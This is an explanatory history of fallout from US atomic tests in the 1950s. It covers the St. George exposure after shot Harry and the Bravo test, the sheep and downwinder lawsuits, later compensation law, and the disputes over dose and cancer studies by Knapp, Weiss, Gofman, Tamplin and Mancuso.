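President Truman approved the Nevada site in December 1950. Testing there was quicker and cheaper than in the Pacific, and the Korean War had made the Pacific range seem less secure, according to Christensen's (1982) ruling in *Bulloch v. United States*, a lawsuit over dead sheep. By 1962 the AEC had exploded more than 100 bombs in the open air.

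*Allen v. United States* (Logan, 1987), an appeal in a case brought by people living downwind, describes who controlled the tests. The president approved each series, and the AEC adopted detailed plans for each explosion. A Test Manager could postpone a shot because of the weather. He delegated monitoring to a Radiological Safety Officer and public statements to a Test Information Officer. The safety officer therefore did not control what the public heard, and the manager above both officers was also responsible for firing the bombs.

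By the mid-1950s the AEC's guideline for people living near the site was 3.9 roentgens of gamma radiation in a year. This was the amount a radiation worker was allowed in 13 weeks, at 0.3 roentgens a week. The present American limit for a member of the public from nuclear operations is about a fortieth of the 1950s figure. The guideline covered only radiation from outside the body, so a child could stay well below it while drinking milk that contained iodine-131.

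Before each shot, an advisory panel that included meteorologists and health physicists studied where the wind would take the fallout. Monitors with radiation meters drove to assigned places along the likely path, while aircraft followed the cloud and surveyed the ground. The AEC also gave film badges to some residents, but not all.

The monitors could get people indoors, at least in a small place. On 24 March 1953 a shot called Nancy dropped fallout on Lincoln Mine, a settlement of about 300 people northeast of the site, and readings rose to about 600 milliroentgens an hour. The test organization told residents to take shelter. About two hours later it let them go out, but advised them to stay indoors as much as possible for the rest of the day. After another shot that spring, Simon, monitors set up roadblocks and washed contaminated cars.

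### Harry and St. George, 19 May 1953

Nancy, Simon and Harry were part of the Upshot-Knothole series, in which the AEC fired eleven shots between 17 March and 4 June 1953, about one every eight days. Before Harry, the ninth shot, the panel waited 72 hours for a forecast of winds that would carry the fallout northeast, a real concession to safety on such a tight schedule. The forecast on the evening of 18 May was encouraging, and the reports stayed favorable through the night.

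The bomb exploded at 5:05 the next morning with a force of about 32 kilotons. Its fallout traveled east toward St. George, Utah, a town of about 4,500 people. Around nine o'clock, Frank Butrico, the AEC monitor there, saw his readings climb to a worrying level and contacted William Johnson at the test site.

Accounts of the next hour differ. According to the AEC, residents stayed indoors from about 9:30 to 11:30. RallyPoint's *Dirty Harry put radiation needle off the dial*, a retelling that quotes the trial judge in *Allen*, says the monitor, Butrico, met the mayor, who arranged for a Cedar City radio station to broadcast a warning at 10:15. Butrico may have reached some people before the broadcast, but it seems unlikely that most of the town was indoors by 9:30 if the radio warning came 45 minutes later. The judge found that nobody made any other effort to reach the towns to the east.

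*Atmospheric Atomic Testing in Nevada, Shot Harry, and the Agency of Nature* (Rice, 2023) describes allegations that the AEC falsified a report on when the protective measures began and how well they worked. The 45 minutes matter mainly as evidence about the AEC's honesty. Butrico later estimated that the radiation could have reached 320 milliroentgens an hour for about 20 minutes. Someone outside for the whole peak would have received about 0.1 roentgens, a small part of the 2.5 rads the AEC estimated for a lifetime in St. George after Harry.

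Most of the dose came later, from fallout on the ground. As a rough rule, the dose rate from fresh fallout decreases with time raised to the power of 1.2, so it drops tenfold whenever its age increases sevenfold. If the rate is R roentgens an hour at t hours after the explosion, the total dose outdoors from then on is about

R × t / 0.2 = 5 × R × t

With R at 0.32 and t at about 4.5 hours, this gives 7 roentgens, almost three times the AEC's figure. The peak was short, so much of it probably came from the passing cloud rather than the ground, and the AEC's lower estimate may well be reasonable. But that estimate was below the 3.9-roentgen guideline by less than the uncertainty in this kind of calculation. Two people at a nearby ranch could have received about five rads if they stayed there for life.

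The monitors had to decide what to tell residents of St. George when readings there were higher than the forecast had implied and nobody knew how far they would rise. Hundreds of children were at school. An order to evacuate could have caused a panic and brought people outside while the fallout was heaviest. Staying indoors kept radioactive dust off people's skin and out of their lungs, though it did little to reduce their long-term dose. Given what the monitors could measure that morning, advising people to stay indoors was probably right, though it would have been better to do so an hour earlier.

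They gave much less advice about what to do afterwards. Butrico went back to his motel at about noon and found that the radiation level in his hair was, for a time, as high as the level outdoors. He showered several times that afternoon. He later said that Johnson had not brought up telling residents to wash.

Two days after the test, the local newspaper complained in *Atomic Fall Out* (Iron County Record, 1953) that the AEC had called none of the fallout levels hazardous while asking families to stay indoors and checking motorists' cars. The messages were compatible, because a precaution can be sensible when a reading is rising, but a resident who heard both could not judge how worried to be. The newspaper was worried about the tourist season and also asked whether the radiation would come and go or accumulate in people's bodies. Some of the radioactive iodine and strontium would accumulate,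 at least for a time.

### The Bravo test, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. At the weather briefing around midnight, forecasters reported that the winds had become less favorable, with some blowing towards inhabited atolls to the east. The commanders thought these winds were too weak to carry dangerous fallout that far and went ahead. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected.

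Fallout began to land on Rongelap, more than 100 miles away, within hours. The military flew 28 American weather staff off a neighboring atoll on 2 March and moved the people of Rongelap on 3 March, about two days after the explosion. It moved the people of Utirik, who lived farther away, a day later. The people of Rongelap had received roughly 175 rad by the time they left. According to the rule for how fresh fallout decays, about half of that dose came in the first nine hours, so even an evacuation on the evening of the explosion would have spared them much of it.

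On 11 March the AEC announced that the islanders had unexpectedly received some radiation and were well. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, visited the Pacific and told reporters on 31 March that the islanders had seemed well and happy to him. By then many people from Rongelap had skin burns and were losing their hair. Strauss also suggested that a chemical in the coral dust, rather than radiation, had caused skin injuries among the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the 23 fishermen died that September. Strauss blamed the exposures mostly on the wind, which was partly fair, but the forecasters had seen some of the danger before the commanders decided to fire.

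### What the first veterinarians found

The best-documented dispute over fallout in Utah concerned sheep. At the time of the Nancy and Harry tests, 11,710 sheep were grazing between 40 miles north and 160 miles east of the test site. That spring and summer, 1,420 lambing ewes and 2,970 new lambs died. Some of the animals had sores on their faces and bodies, and many lambs were born dead or about half the normal size.

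Government veterinarians began to arrive in early June, after the carcasses were gone. They examined a few surviving sheep that one owner had picked out for their similar sores. Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian at a Navy radiation laboratory, found radioactivity in the bone marrow and concluded that radiation was "at least a contributing factor." R. E. Thompsett, who ran a pet hospital at Los Alamos under an AEC contract, thought the sores matched those on cattle near the first atomic bomb test in 1945. He also pointed out that one owner had moved his herd away in February, before the tests began, and had seen nothing similar.

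Kichas (2015) writes in *Downwind in Utah*, an account from the state archives, that the AEC immediately classified these reports and gave them to neither the ranchers nor the county. It then organized a second investigation by people with closer ties to the agency. In January 1954 the AEC published its conclusion that radiation had neither caused nor contributed to the losses. The Public Health Service and the federal Bureau of Animal Industry agreed with this conclusion. Utah's health department reviewed the report but did not agree.

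Stephen Brower, the county's agricultural agent, later recalled that Paul Pearson of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine had told him the AEC could not risk setting a precedent by paying the owners, but might help fund a study of the range. The AEC later provided $25,000 for one. Brower's memory is weak evidence for Pearson's exact words, but fear of lawsuits had already shaped the AEC's rules on medical reports.

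### How the veterinarians' opinions changed

The owners sued in February 1955. Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian working for the AEC at Oak Ridge, helped the government's lawyers prepare. He wrote to Veenstra in March that he did not want the Veterinary Corps to go into the case divided, and then spent three hours with him in San Francisco.

On 7 April Veenstra drafted a long reply. He objected that Hanford's experiments had used healthy sheep and a single radioactive element, whereas the Utah animals were underfed and had swallowed a mixture of elements. Only about a thousandth of the radioactivity they ate would have been iodine-131, so a normal thyroid did not rule out damage to the bone marrow. He marked the letter as unsent and gave a copy to John Finn, a Justice Department lawyer. The same day he wrote another letter by hand, in which he abandoned his opinion.

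Judge Christensen took this as a sign of improper pressure, and it does look like one. But Veenstra's unsent letter was less defiant than Christensen suggested. Near the end, Veenstra conceded that Oak Ridge had apparently examined far more samples, and that its conclusion must therefore be more realistic than his own. He asked to see the data before making any official statement. A scientist could honestly change his mind on those grounds, though he would normally wait to see the data first.

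The evidence of pressure on Thompsett is stronger, because Trum did more than try to persuade him. In May 1955 Trum sent him a "model letter" for withdrawing his opinion, and Thompsett signed it with minor changes. According to Kichas, Thompsett depended on AEC money for his animal hospital.

The table follows Christensen's findings about the four veterinarians.

| Veterinarian | Opinion before the trial | Part in the 1956 trial |
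|---|---|---|
| Robert Veenstra, Army | Radiation contributed | Testified that it had or might have contributed |
| R. E. Thompsett, AEC contractor | Radiation contributed | Had signed a retraction; neither side called him |
| Monroe Holmes, Public Health Service | Radiation was or might have been a cause | Supported the government on the cause |
| Arthur Wolff, Public Health Service | Could not rule radiation out | Testified only about his tissue measurements |

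Before the trial, the owners' lawyers asked in writing whether anyone involved in the investigation had disagreed with the AEC's report. The government answered that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed. The lawyers already had Veenstra's and Thompsett's first reports, so they knew the original opinions. But the answer suggested that all the doubters had since changed their minds, which discouraged the lawyers from questioning them closely.

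### The 1956 judgment

Judge A. Sherman Christensen, who would rule on the case again in 1982, heard *Bulloch v. United States* for fourteen days without a jury. His opinion (Christenson, 1956, as one copy misspells his name) held that the AEC had a duty to find out who was in the path of the fallout and warn them in time. The AEC had warned none of the herders and had not tried to locate their herds, so the government could have been liable if fallout had injured the sheep.

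But the judge found that it had not. Leading experts testified that the largest possible dose was too small to harm a sheep, and the herders and their camp horses and dogs had shown no ill effects. The government attributed the deaths to extreme cold during lambing and shearing, poor food and common diseases. The judge admitted in his oral decision that he was not satisfied about the exact cause. When the owners' lawyer, Dan Bushnell, alleged a cover-up, the judge asked whether he was really to believe that investigators would conceal a danger to human beings, and Bushnell replied that he himself believed it.

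### The 1982 ruling and its reversal

Congressional hearings in 1979 uncovered more documents, and in 1981 the owners asked the court to set the judgment aside. A House subcommittee had already concluded that the government had lied about the dangers of the 1953 fallout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests*. Christensen heard four days of evidence, ruled in August 1982 that the government had committed a fraud on his court, and ordered a new trial.

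The most important evidence was a Hanford experiment that he had not heard about in 1956. Leo Bustad had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes. One group, fed 240 microcuries a day for 450 days, had nine lambs. Four were stillborn, and the rest weighed about half as much as normal. In a group fed 135 microcuries a day, only one of six lambs could stand and nurse without help. Holmes had described similar weakness and stunting in Utah. Yet in his report comparing the two flocks, Bustad wrote that the Utah sheep had none of the radiation damage seen at Hanford, and he mentioned the lamb results only through a footnote citing an earlier paper.

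Bustad explained that the AEC had asked him only about premature births. His explanation made the omission look worse, because only about 20 of the Utah lambs were premature, while more than 2,300 died after a normal pregnancy. Trum told the court that the lamb report would have confused everybody.

Christensen also found that officials had adjusted the radiation maps. One had changed a spot from 10 roentgens to 5 to match another page of the report, although he had readings to support either number. A 1953 AEC staff report put the total gamma dose to the sheep at no more than 5 roentgens. It also listed readings of up to 2 and 4 milliroentgens an hour on the animals' backs, but did not say that they were taken 26 days after exposure. By the decay rule for fresh fallout, those readings imply a total of about 16 to 33 roentgens at the surface of the wool if the dust stayed there from the fifth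 hour. Christensen thought the true exposure was probably between 30 and 100 roentgens, and possibly higher. The dose is more relevant to the AEC's candor than to the cause of death, since even Veenstra had agreed that external gamma rays were not the problem.

Christensen found no broad conspiracy and no motive of personal gain. He believed that the officials wanted to protect weapons testing and that at least one government lawyer knowingly helped conceal facts from him. He did not decide what had killed the sheep.

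In 1985 the federal appeals court reversed him. Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, wrote for the majority that at the first trial the owners could have used nearly everything they now complained about. They had the AEC's investigation files and the basic radiation data, and they could have questioned the experts. Witnesses accused of suppressing evidence had testified and denied doing so. The AEC's dose estimates had changed during the investigation, but always upward. Seth also gave little weight to the 1979 hearings, where only the owners' side was heard.

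The majority had a strong scientific point about the lambs. Hanford's affected ewes had damaged thyroids, and the Utah ewes did not. Many things can make a newborn lamb weak, so the state of the mother's thyroid was a better test for iodine. The quantities also support the government's case. Bustad saw the same effects when ewes received iodine for only two months of pregnancy. If 135 microcuries a day was enough over that time, the total was about 8,000 microcuries per ewe. Iodine on pasture decays, so after a single deposit of fallout, a ewe's total intake would be at most about 11.6 times what she ate on the first day. To match the experiment, she would have had to eat roughly 700 microcuries that day. This does not answer Veenstra's argument about other radioactive elements, which investigators had barely measured.

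Two of the seven appeal judges dissented. Monroe McKay wrote that the trial judge had watched the witnesses and knew better than anyone how the missing report would have affected his decision. He also thought a well-placed footnote could hide a document without quite withholding it. Seth and Christensen disagreed on whether the Hanford results were available. Seth wrote that the data were public in 1953, while Christensen found that Bustad published no complete report until 1957.

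The Supreme Court left the reversal in place in 1986, so the new trial never took place. The letters are good evidence that Trum worked to remove disagreement among the government's own experts, but much weaker evidence that radiation killed the sheep. New dose calculations for the 1982 hearing mostly supported the government, though a former AEC analyst, Harold Knapp, disputed their assumptions. Wolff, whose opinion was perhaps the most sensible, thought the 1956 judgment was legally correct on the evidence but had never heard a satisfactory explanation of the illness that excluded fallout.

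### Allen v. United States

People living downwind also sued over their own illnesses. Nearly 1,200 plaintiffs alleged about 500 deaths and injuries, and Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as test cases. In May 1984 he decided nine against the government and fourteen in its favor, leaving one unresolved.

Jenkins criticized both the monitoring and the warnings. The AEC had given film badges to only some residents and had not measured iodine in people's thyroids. It had also decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern." Holland had given the same reason in his 1947 classification proposal. The finding about milk needs some qualification, because the test organization did send staff to investigate milk from the St. George area after Harry.

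The appeals court reversed the nine awards in 1987 without deciding whether fallout had caused the cancers. American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", a choice that the law leaves to officials. Logan held that Congress had told the AEC to protect health and left it to decide how, so it did not matter whether the AEC had decided carelessly. The plaintiffs could not identify any required measurement that the safety officer had skipped or any required announcement that the information officer had failed to make. Logan agreed that the government could probably have made better plans.

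Under the ruling, the government might have been liable for a missed milk sample if the AEC's plans had required one from every dairy, but it was immune because the plans left sampling to officials' judgment. The same defense would probably have defeated the ranchers' first lawsuit by then, although the judge rejected it in 1956. McKay agreed with the result in *Allen* because he thought Supreme Court precedent required it, but he complained that the old rule that the king can do no wrong still largely applied. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to LSU Law Center's *Atomic Fallout Cases*.

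### Compensation after 2025

After the courts refused compensation, Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which included an apology and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties downwind of the Nevada site during the tests and later developed one of a list of cancers. Claimants did not have to prove that fallout had caused their illness, which would have been impossible for almost any individual cancer.

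Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990) reported that the House Judiciary Committee removed a section of the bill that would have paid ranchers for their animals, and that the bill's sponsor, Wayne Owens, said Congress did not want to deal with the sheep. The ranchers got nothing, and some families that had gone into debt after 1953 never recovered.

The program stopped accepting claims in June 2024, when Congress let it expire. A budget law signed on 4 July 2025 revived it and raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000. Claimants now generally need to have lived in an affected area for one year rather than two. The affected areas include all of New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb test took place, all of Utah and Idaho, and parts of Nevada and Arizona. The law also covers some people who lived near Manhattan Project waste in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska.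 The program still excludes Marshall Islanders, for whom the United States set up a separate $150 million fund in 1986, and people downwind of Hanford. New claims are due by the end of 2027.

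## Estimating harm when the employer disputes the result

In 1990 Congress could compensate downwinders without proving what had caused their cancers, but anyone who wanted to know how much harm the program had done had to estimate it, usually with AEC money or data. Harold Knapp estimated the doses to infants' thyroids in 1963. Edward Weiss counted leukemia deaths in Utah in 1965. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin calculated how many cancers the permitted public dose would cause, and in 1977 Thomas Mancuso, Alice Stewart and George Kneale published a study of deaths among Hanford workers. The AEC or its successor disputed all four results. Some of the objections were scientifically sound, and they should be judged separately from what officials did to the reports and the researchers.

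### Knapp's estimate for St. George

Knapp was a mathematician in the AEC's Fallout Studies Branch. In the summer of 1962, fallout from two Nevada tests, Small Boy and Sedan, landed on farms where monitors measured the radiation over the pasture and the iodine-131 in the milk. The AEC had hardly any milk readings from the 1950s. In *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products from Nevada* (1963), Knapp used the 1962 measurements to estimate how much iodine-131 the earlier tests had put into milk.

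Knapp's main example was St. George after the Harry test. Monitors had recorded 16 milliroentgens an hour in the surrounding dairy country 36 hours after the explosion, and Knapp put the rate at 24 hours at about 27. If the fallout had its normal mix of fission products, each milliroentgen an hour at 24 hours meant about 100 picocuries (trillionths of a curie) of iodine-131 per square centimeter of ground. At 27 milliroentgens an hour, each square meter of pasture would have held about 27 microcuries.

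In 1962, iodine-131 in milk peaked at 25,000 to 100,000 picocuries a liter for each milliroentgen an hour of radiation. The low figure came from Alamo, Nevada, and the high one was close to the result from nearby Caliente. Applying these ratios to St. George gives a peak of 675,000 to 2.7 million picocuries a liter, about four days after the fallout arrived. The level in milk then halved roughly every five days.

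Knapp calculated the dose to the thyroid, in rads, as

0.000171 × L × T × f × I / M

where L is the liters of milk a person drinks each day, T is the number of days in which the iodine in the milk halves, f is the fraction of swallowed iodine that reaches the thyroid, and M is the weight of the thyroid in grams. I is a starting level of iodine in the milk, about a third higher than the peak, which he got by extending the later decline back to the second day.

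He assumed that an infant drinks one liter of milk a day and has a 2-gram thyroid with an uptake of 30 percent. At the low end of his range, with T at 5 days and I at 900,000, the infant swallows about 6.5 microcuries in all and the thyroid receives about 115 rads. At the high end, the dose is about 460 rads. An adult's thyroid weighs roughly ten times as much, so an adult drinking the same milk would receive about a tenth of the dose.

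The March report gave 76 to 380 rads for St. George, although its own conversion factors give 97 to 486. The error hardly affects the conclusion. By June, Knapp had settled on 120 to 440 rads. The AEC had put the lifetime external dose in St. George after Harry at 2.5 rads, so by Knapp's June estimate an infant's thyroid could have received 50 to 180 times as much from milk. In 1961 the Federal Radiation Council had set a guide of 0.5 rem a year for the average thyroid dose to a group of the public.

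The weakest step was estimating the iodine in milk from the iodine on pasture. Knapp's ratios varied fourfold between farms, and he was applying them to a test nine years earlier, with a different kind of explosion and much heavier fallout. He also complained that readings from different teams' instruments differed by a factor of two or three. But he could check his result against the work of Garner, a British researcher who had used the Windscale fire to estimate the worst case for a British farm. For the same amount of iodine on the ground, Garner's figure was 160,000 picocuries a liter, and Knapp's range was below that.

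He also proposed some cheap precautions. The AEC should list every dairy herd and family cow within 150 miles of the test site, give monitors a portable instrument for testing milk, and warn cow owners wherever the reading at 24 hours passed 0.2 milliroentgens an hour. The reading at St. George in 1953 had been about 135 times higher.

### The AEC's response to Knapp

The AEC's Division of Operational Safety was responsible for the fallout guidelines, which Knapp's work called into question because they covered only external radiation. In 1962 the AEC had asked the division whether the agency needed new ones. In *Radiation Protection Guides for Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Nathan Woodruff, the division's director, recommended against any change. He argued that the public had accepted the existing guidelines and might doubt them if new ones were issued. He acknowledged that iodine-131 might need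 its own guideline, but wanted to wait for more research.

Knapp was already doing that research. In September 1962, he sent the head of the Division of Biology and Medicine a first report on radioactive iodine, marked for official use only (*Harold Knapp memorandum to Charles L. Dunham, September 13, 1962*). He finished a longer paper on 1 June 1963. Gordon Dunning, Woodruff's deputy, answered within two weeks in an 18-page memorandum (*Gordon M. Dunning memorandum to Nathan H. Woodruff, June 14, 1963*).

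Woodruff at first passed on only the technical comments from Dunning's memorandum. Three days later, Woodruff forwarded the complete memorandum and endorsed all of it in *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"* (1963). The rest of the memorandum was presumably not about the science.

The AEC also appointed a special committee, led by Wright Langham of Los Alamos, to review the paper. One member, Oliver Placak, ran the off-site monitoring that Knapp had criticized. Another was Gofman, who recalled decades later that AEC officials had asked the committee to help stop publication because they had been telling people for years that the fallout was harmless. By then Gofman was one of the AEC's best-known opponents, so his memory of the wording deserves some caution. But Woodruff had given much the same reason in writing for not changing the guides.

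If officials tried to stop the paper, they failed quickly. The AEC issued it as a technical report, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed it in the record of its fallout hearings that August. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a citizens' group in St. Louis, said at the same hearings that infants in St. George had received 100 to 700 rads. A scientist in Utah estimated the dose at 68 rads, using a method he considered less reliable.

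When Knapp (1963) replied to Dunning and Woodruff on 27 June, he wrote on the letterhead of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advised the Pentagon. He gave no reason for the move. He may have left because of the dispute, but there is much less evidence of retaliation than of an attempt to limit the report's circulation.

The AEC's scientists eventually accepted dose estimates of this size. Holland (1966), then head of Knapp's old branch, pointed to a report from the AEC's Livermore laboratory that estimated a thyroid dose of about 50 rads for milk-drinking children around Salt Lake City from 1952 to 1955. Salt Lake City is more than 250 miles farther by road from the test site than St. George is.

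### Leukemia in two Utah counties

Weiss, who worked for the Public Health Service rather than the AEC, wrote *Leukemia Mortality in Southwestern Utah, 1950-1964* (1965). He collected every death certificate that named leukemia as a cause of death for a resident of Washington or Iron County, which included St. George and Cedar City and had about 20,000 people between them. Based on national leukemia death rates for each age and sex, 19.2 deaths would have been expected over the fifteen years. He found 28.

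Six of the deaths came in 1959. Weiss calculated that a population averaging two deaths a year had less than a 2 percent chance of six or more in one year. That is correct for a year chosen beforehand, but he had looked at fifteen years. The chance that at least one of them would have six or more deaths is about 22 percent. The total of 28 deaths is better evidence, since a population with 19.2 expected deaths would have 28 or more about 3.5 percent of the time.

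Public Health Service physicians reviewed the medical records and could not confirm three of the diagnoses. Without those three, chance alone would produce the result about 12 percent of the time. But that test is too strict, because the national rates must also include some doubtful diagnoses. Weiss wrote that nothing except long residence in the area linked a cluster of seven cases from 1959 and 1960 to fallout or to any other cause, and he did not claim that fallout had caused the deaths.

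The AEC saw a draft before the Public Health Service had released anything. Its staff prepared a critique, probably the unsigned *Comments on "Leukemia Mortality in Southwestern Utah"*. That document made a strong objection using the best-known risk estimate of the time, by the geneticist E. B. Lewis, which was one leukemia case a year per rad in a million people. Dunning had estimated external doses of 2.5 to 5 roentgens over much of Washington County. For 21,000 people, that comes to one extra case every ten to twenty years, but Weiss had found about nine extra cases in fifteen years. Either most of the excess was due to chance, or the AEC was badly wrong about the dose or the risk.

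The critics also thought doctors in an area famous for fallout would be unlikely to miss a case of leukemia, which could inflate the count compared with the rest of the country. This is plausible for elderly patients with chronic leukemia, but less so for children with the acute form.

In *PHS Studies in Utah*, Dunning (1965) warned Dwight Ink, an assistant general manager of the AEC, about the Public Health Service's plans, hoping to head off a fallout scare. The two agencies met on 2 September 1965. Ink complained that the Public Health Service had not kept the AEC informed, but withdrew the complaint when Public Health Service staff showed how often they had been in touch with Dunning.

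The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) later wrote to the Surgeon General that it favored studies in southern Utah but doubted they would give clear results. It asked how much leukemia rates varied among other groups of about 20,000 people, which was the right question. The Public Health Service could have published the paper with an answer, but it left the paper unpublished for more than a decade.

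In the late 1970s The Washington Post obtained the documents and reported that the Public Health Service had apparently ignored its own investigator. The newspaper's inquiries led Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, to order a search of federal files for other studies of illness in Utah. Weiss seems to have kept working. *Surgically Treated Thyroid Disease Among Young People in Utah, 1943-1962*, by Weiss, Olsen and colleagues, reported an apparent rise in thyroid surgery among people in their twenties, so the Public Health Service did not stop him from publishing on the subject.

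The Public Health Service also went ahead with examining children's thyroids. Its *Utah-Nevada Population Study* covered 2,230 children in Washington County, and its staff kept the AEC and the White House press office informed about announcements. According to Time's *Radiation Fallout in Utah*, doctors found nodules in 70 of 2,000 children in St. George and in 25 of 1,400 in Safford, an Arizona town with little fallout. A gap that wide would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. None of the nodules was cancerous, and the hospital admitted the 13 children with the most prominent ones without publicity.

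### Gofman, Tamplin and the permitted dose

In 1963 the AEC set up a biomedical division at Livermore to study the effects of radiation, and put Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist, in charge. Tamplin, a biophysicist, led a group there that estimated doses.

Their trouble began when Tamplin tried to refute a 1969 claim by the physicist Ernest Sternglass that fallout had killed 400,000 infants in the United States. Tamplin calculated that the number was at most about 4,000. By Gofman's account, AEC officials were pleased with the rebuttal but asked Tamplin to leave his own estimate out of the version for the general public, and he refused.

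That October Gofman and Tamplin turned to the federal guideline for public radiation exposure, which allowed an average of 0.17 rad a year from sources other than medicine and natural background. At that level, people would accumulate about 5 rads over 30 years. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that each rad raised a person's risk of dying of cancer by 1 percent, so cancer deaths would rise by 5 percent. The United States then had about 320,000 cancer deaths a year, so the increase would be 16,000 a year. They wanted the guideline cut at least tenfold, and soon doubled their estimate to 32,000.

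AEC scientists answered that nobody was planning to expose the whole country to the radiation limit, and nuclear power stations gave the average person a minute fraction of it. They were right, and some press reports had treated the estimated 16,000 deaths as a forecast. But if power stations could stay so far below the limit, tightening it would have cost the industry little. The AEC also objected that the estimate assumed that risk was proportional to dose even at the lowest levels, which nobody had shown. However, the AEC could not rule this out, and regulators already used the same assumption.

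Over the next year Tamplin lost all but one of about a dozen staff. Gofman, who had already stepped down as head of the division, learned that the AEC wanted to stop funding his research on chromosomes and cancer. He left Livermore in 1973, and Tamplin followed a year or two later. The laboratory's managers denied retaliating and blamed a tight budget and other priorities. Budgets were tight, but that alone is hard to accept as the reason for such a large cut to one group within months of its leader's public dispute with the agency funding it. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of retaliation, although no order to punish the two men has come to light.

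In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the same dose would cause 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year, with about 6,000 the most likely, and judged the guideline needlessly high. By then the AEC had proposed to limit the dose near new reactors to a few thousandths of a rem a year, well below what Gofman and Tamplin had demanded.

### Mancuso and the Hanford workers

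Mancuso, an occupational physician at the University of Pittsburgh, began studying the health of AEC workers, including those at Hanford, under a contract with the agency in the mid-1960s. For years he found no effect and told the AEC that it was too early to expect one. In 1974 Samuel Milham, a physician with the Washington State health department, found more cancers than expected on the death certificates of Hanford workers. AEC officials asked Mancuso to sign a press statement saying that his data showed no such excess. He declined because he thought his results were too preliminary to support a denial.

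The following year the agency decided that Mancuso's contract would end in 1977 and that the work would move to Oak Ridge and to Battelle, the contractor that ran Hanford's research laboratory. Mancuso brought in Stewart, a British epidemiologist who had shown in the 1950s that X-rays during pregnancy raised the risk of childhood cancer, and her statistician, Kneale.

"Radiation Exposures of Hanford Workers Dying from Cancer and Other Causes" (1977) compared the radiation doses on the badge records of about 3,500 male workers who had died, 670 of them from cancer. Those who died of cancer had received slightly higher doses on average. From the difference, the paper estimated that radiation had caused 6 or 7 percent of the cancer deaths, and that about 12 rads was enough to double a worker's risk of dying of cancer. Among survivors of the atomic bombings, the doubling dose was well over 100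 rads.

Other statisticians found serious faults in the method. Cancer had become a larger share of all deaths over the years, and workers who lived longer had more time to accumulate dose. Together, these trends could produce a difference in average dose even if the radiation had done nothing. Kneale and Stewart later published analyses that allowed for age and date and still reported an effect. Ethel Gilbert and Sidney Marks at Battelle, using much the same records, found no overall link between dose and cancer deaths, but did find links to pancreatic cancer and to multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Marks had earlier helped oversee Mancuso's contract as an agency official.

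The agency first said it was ending the contract because Mancuso was about to retire. He was in his early sixties, and the university let professors work until 70. Officials later cited slow progress and poor reviews, though several of the outside reviewers had wanted him to continue. A House subcommittee took up the case in 1978.

Mancuso had no positive result when officials decided to move the Hanford study, so they cannot have been punishing him for finding cancers there, as the popular account of his firing claims. They may have been punishing him for refusing to sign the statement. Or they may have thought an expensive study had produced too little, but then it was odd to begin with his retirement.

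### Iodine-131 since 1997

In 1983 Congress told the government to estimate the iodine-131 doses that Americans had received from the Nevada tests. The National Cancer Institute did not publish its study until 1997. The congressional report *National Cancer Institute's Management of Radiation Studies* blamed the delay on poor management and weak oversight. It also found that the institute had not involved the public or properly answered other agencies' requests for information.

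The researchers used old monitoring data and rainfall records to reconstruct the fallout from 90 tests in each county, then followed the iodine through pasture and milk much as Knapp had done. They estimated that the tests had released about 150 million curies of iodine-131, roughly 200 times Hanford's total for 1944 to 1947. The average thyroid dose across the country was about 2 rads. In the worst counties, several of them in Idaho and Montana, the average was 9 to 16 rads. Young children typically received three to seven times the average for their county.

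A separate team in Utah, led by Richard Kerber, had already estimated individual doses for 2,473 of the people whom the Public Health Service examined as schoolchildren in the 1960s. The doses ranged from zero to 460 rads and averaged 17 among those in Utah. Knapp was therefore right that milk gave children far larger doses than the AEC had counted, and even the top of his range was possible. But his figures were for an infant who drank a liter of milk a day from a cow on contaminated pasture, so they do not describe the average child in St. George.

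Charles Land of the National Cancer Institute later estimated that these doses would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of everyone exposed, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. Knapp had not estimated the number of cancers. The same population would have had about 400,000 thyroid cancers without any fallout. Most thyroid cancer is curable, so the number of deaths would be far smaller.

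Studies that looked for these cancers directly have had mixed results. Kerber's team found 19 thyroid tumors, eight of them malignant. Benign and malignant tumors combined were more common at higher doses, but there were too few cancers to show a trend separately. A comparison of thyroid cancer rates between American counties found no link with total dose, but suggested one for people exposed before their first birthday, the group Knapp had worried about most.

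The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study found no link between radiation dose and thyroid disease. Scott Davis and colleagues at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle examined about 3,440 people born near Hanford between 1940 and 1946. Their estimated thyroid doses averaged 17 rads, and the highest was over 280. Nineteen had had thyroid cancer, which was no more common among those with higher doses.

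The result is good evidence against a very large effect. In children treated with X-rays, the risk of thyroid cancer rises by about 77 percent for every 10 rads. If that applied at Hanford, radiation would have caused about 11 of the 19 cancers, and the rate should have risen visibly with dose. But the dose estimates relied partly on mothers' memories, decades later, of how much milk their children drank, and errors of that kind tend to flatten a real trend. The National Academies criticized the first release of the results, in 1999, as overconfident. Children exposed to iodine-131 from Chernobyl developed thyroid cancer in large numbers, so it would be wrong to conclude from Hanford that the iodine was harmless.

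### Leukemia and other cancers since 1990

The leukemia deaths Weiss studied are harder to judge. In 1990 a University of Utah team led by Walter Stevens compared 1,177 people who had died of leukemia in the state with 5,330 who had died of other causes, and estimated the dose to each person's bone marrow. Those with the highest doses, 0.6 to 3 rads, were about 1.7 times as likely to have died of leukemia as those with the lowest, a result that was barely statistically significant. The association was much stronger for acute leukemia in people who were under 20 when the fallout came down and died before 1964, but that finding was based on very few deaths.

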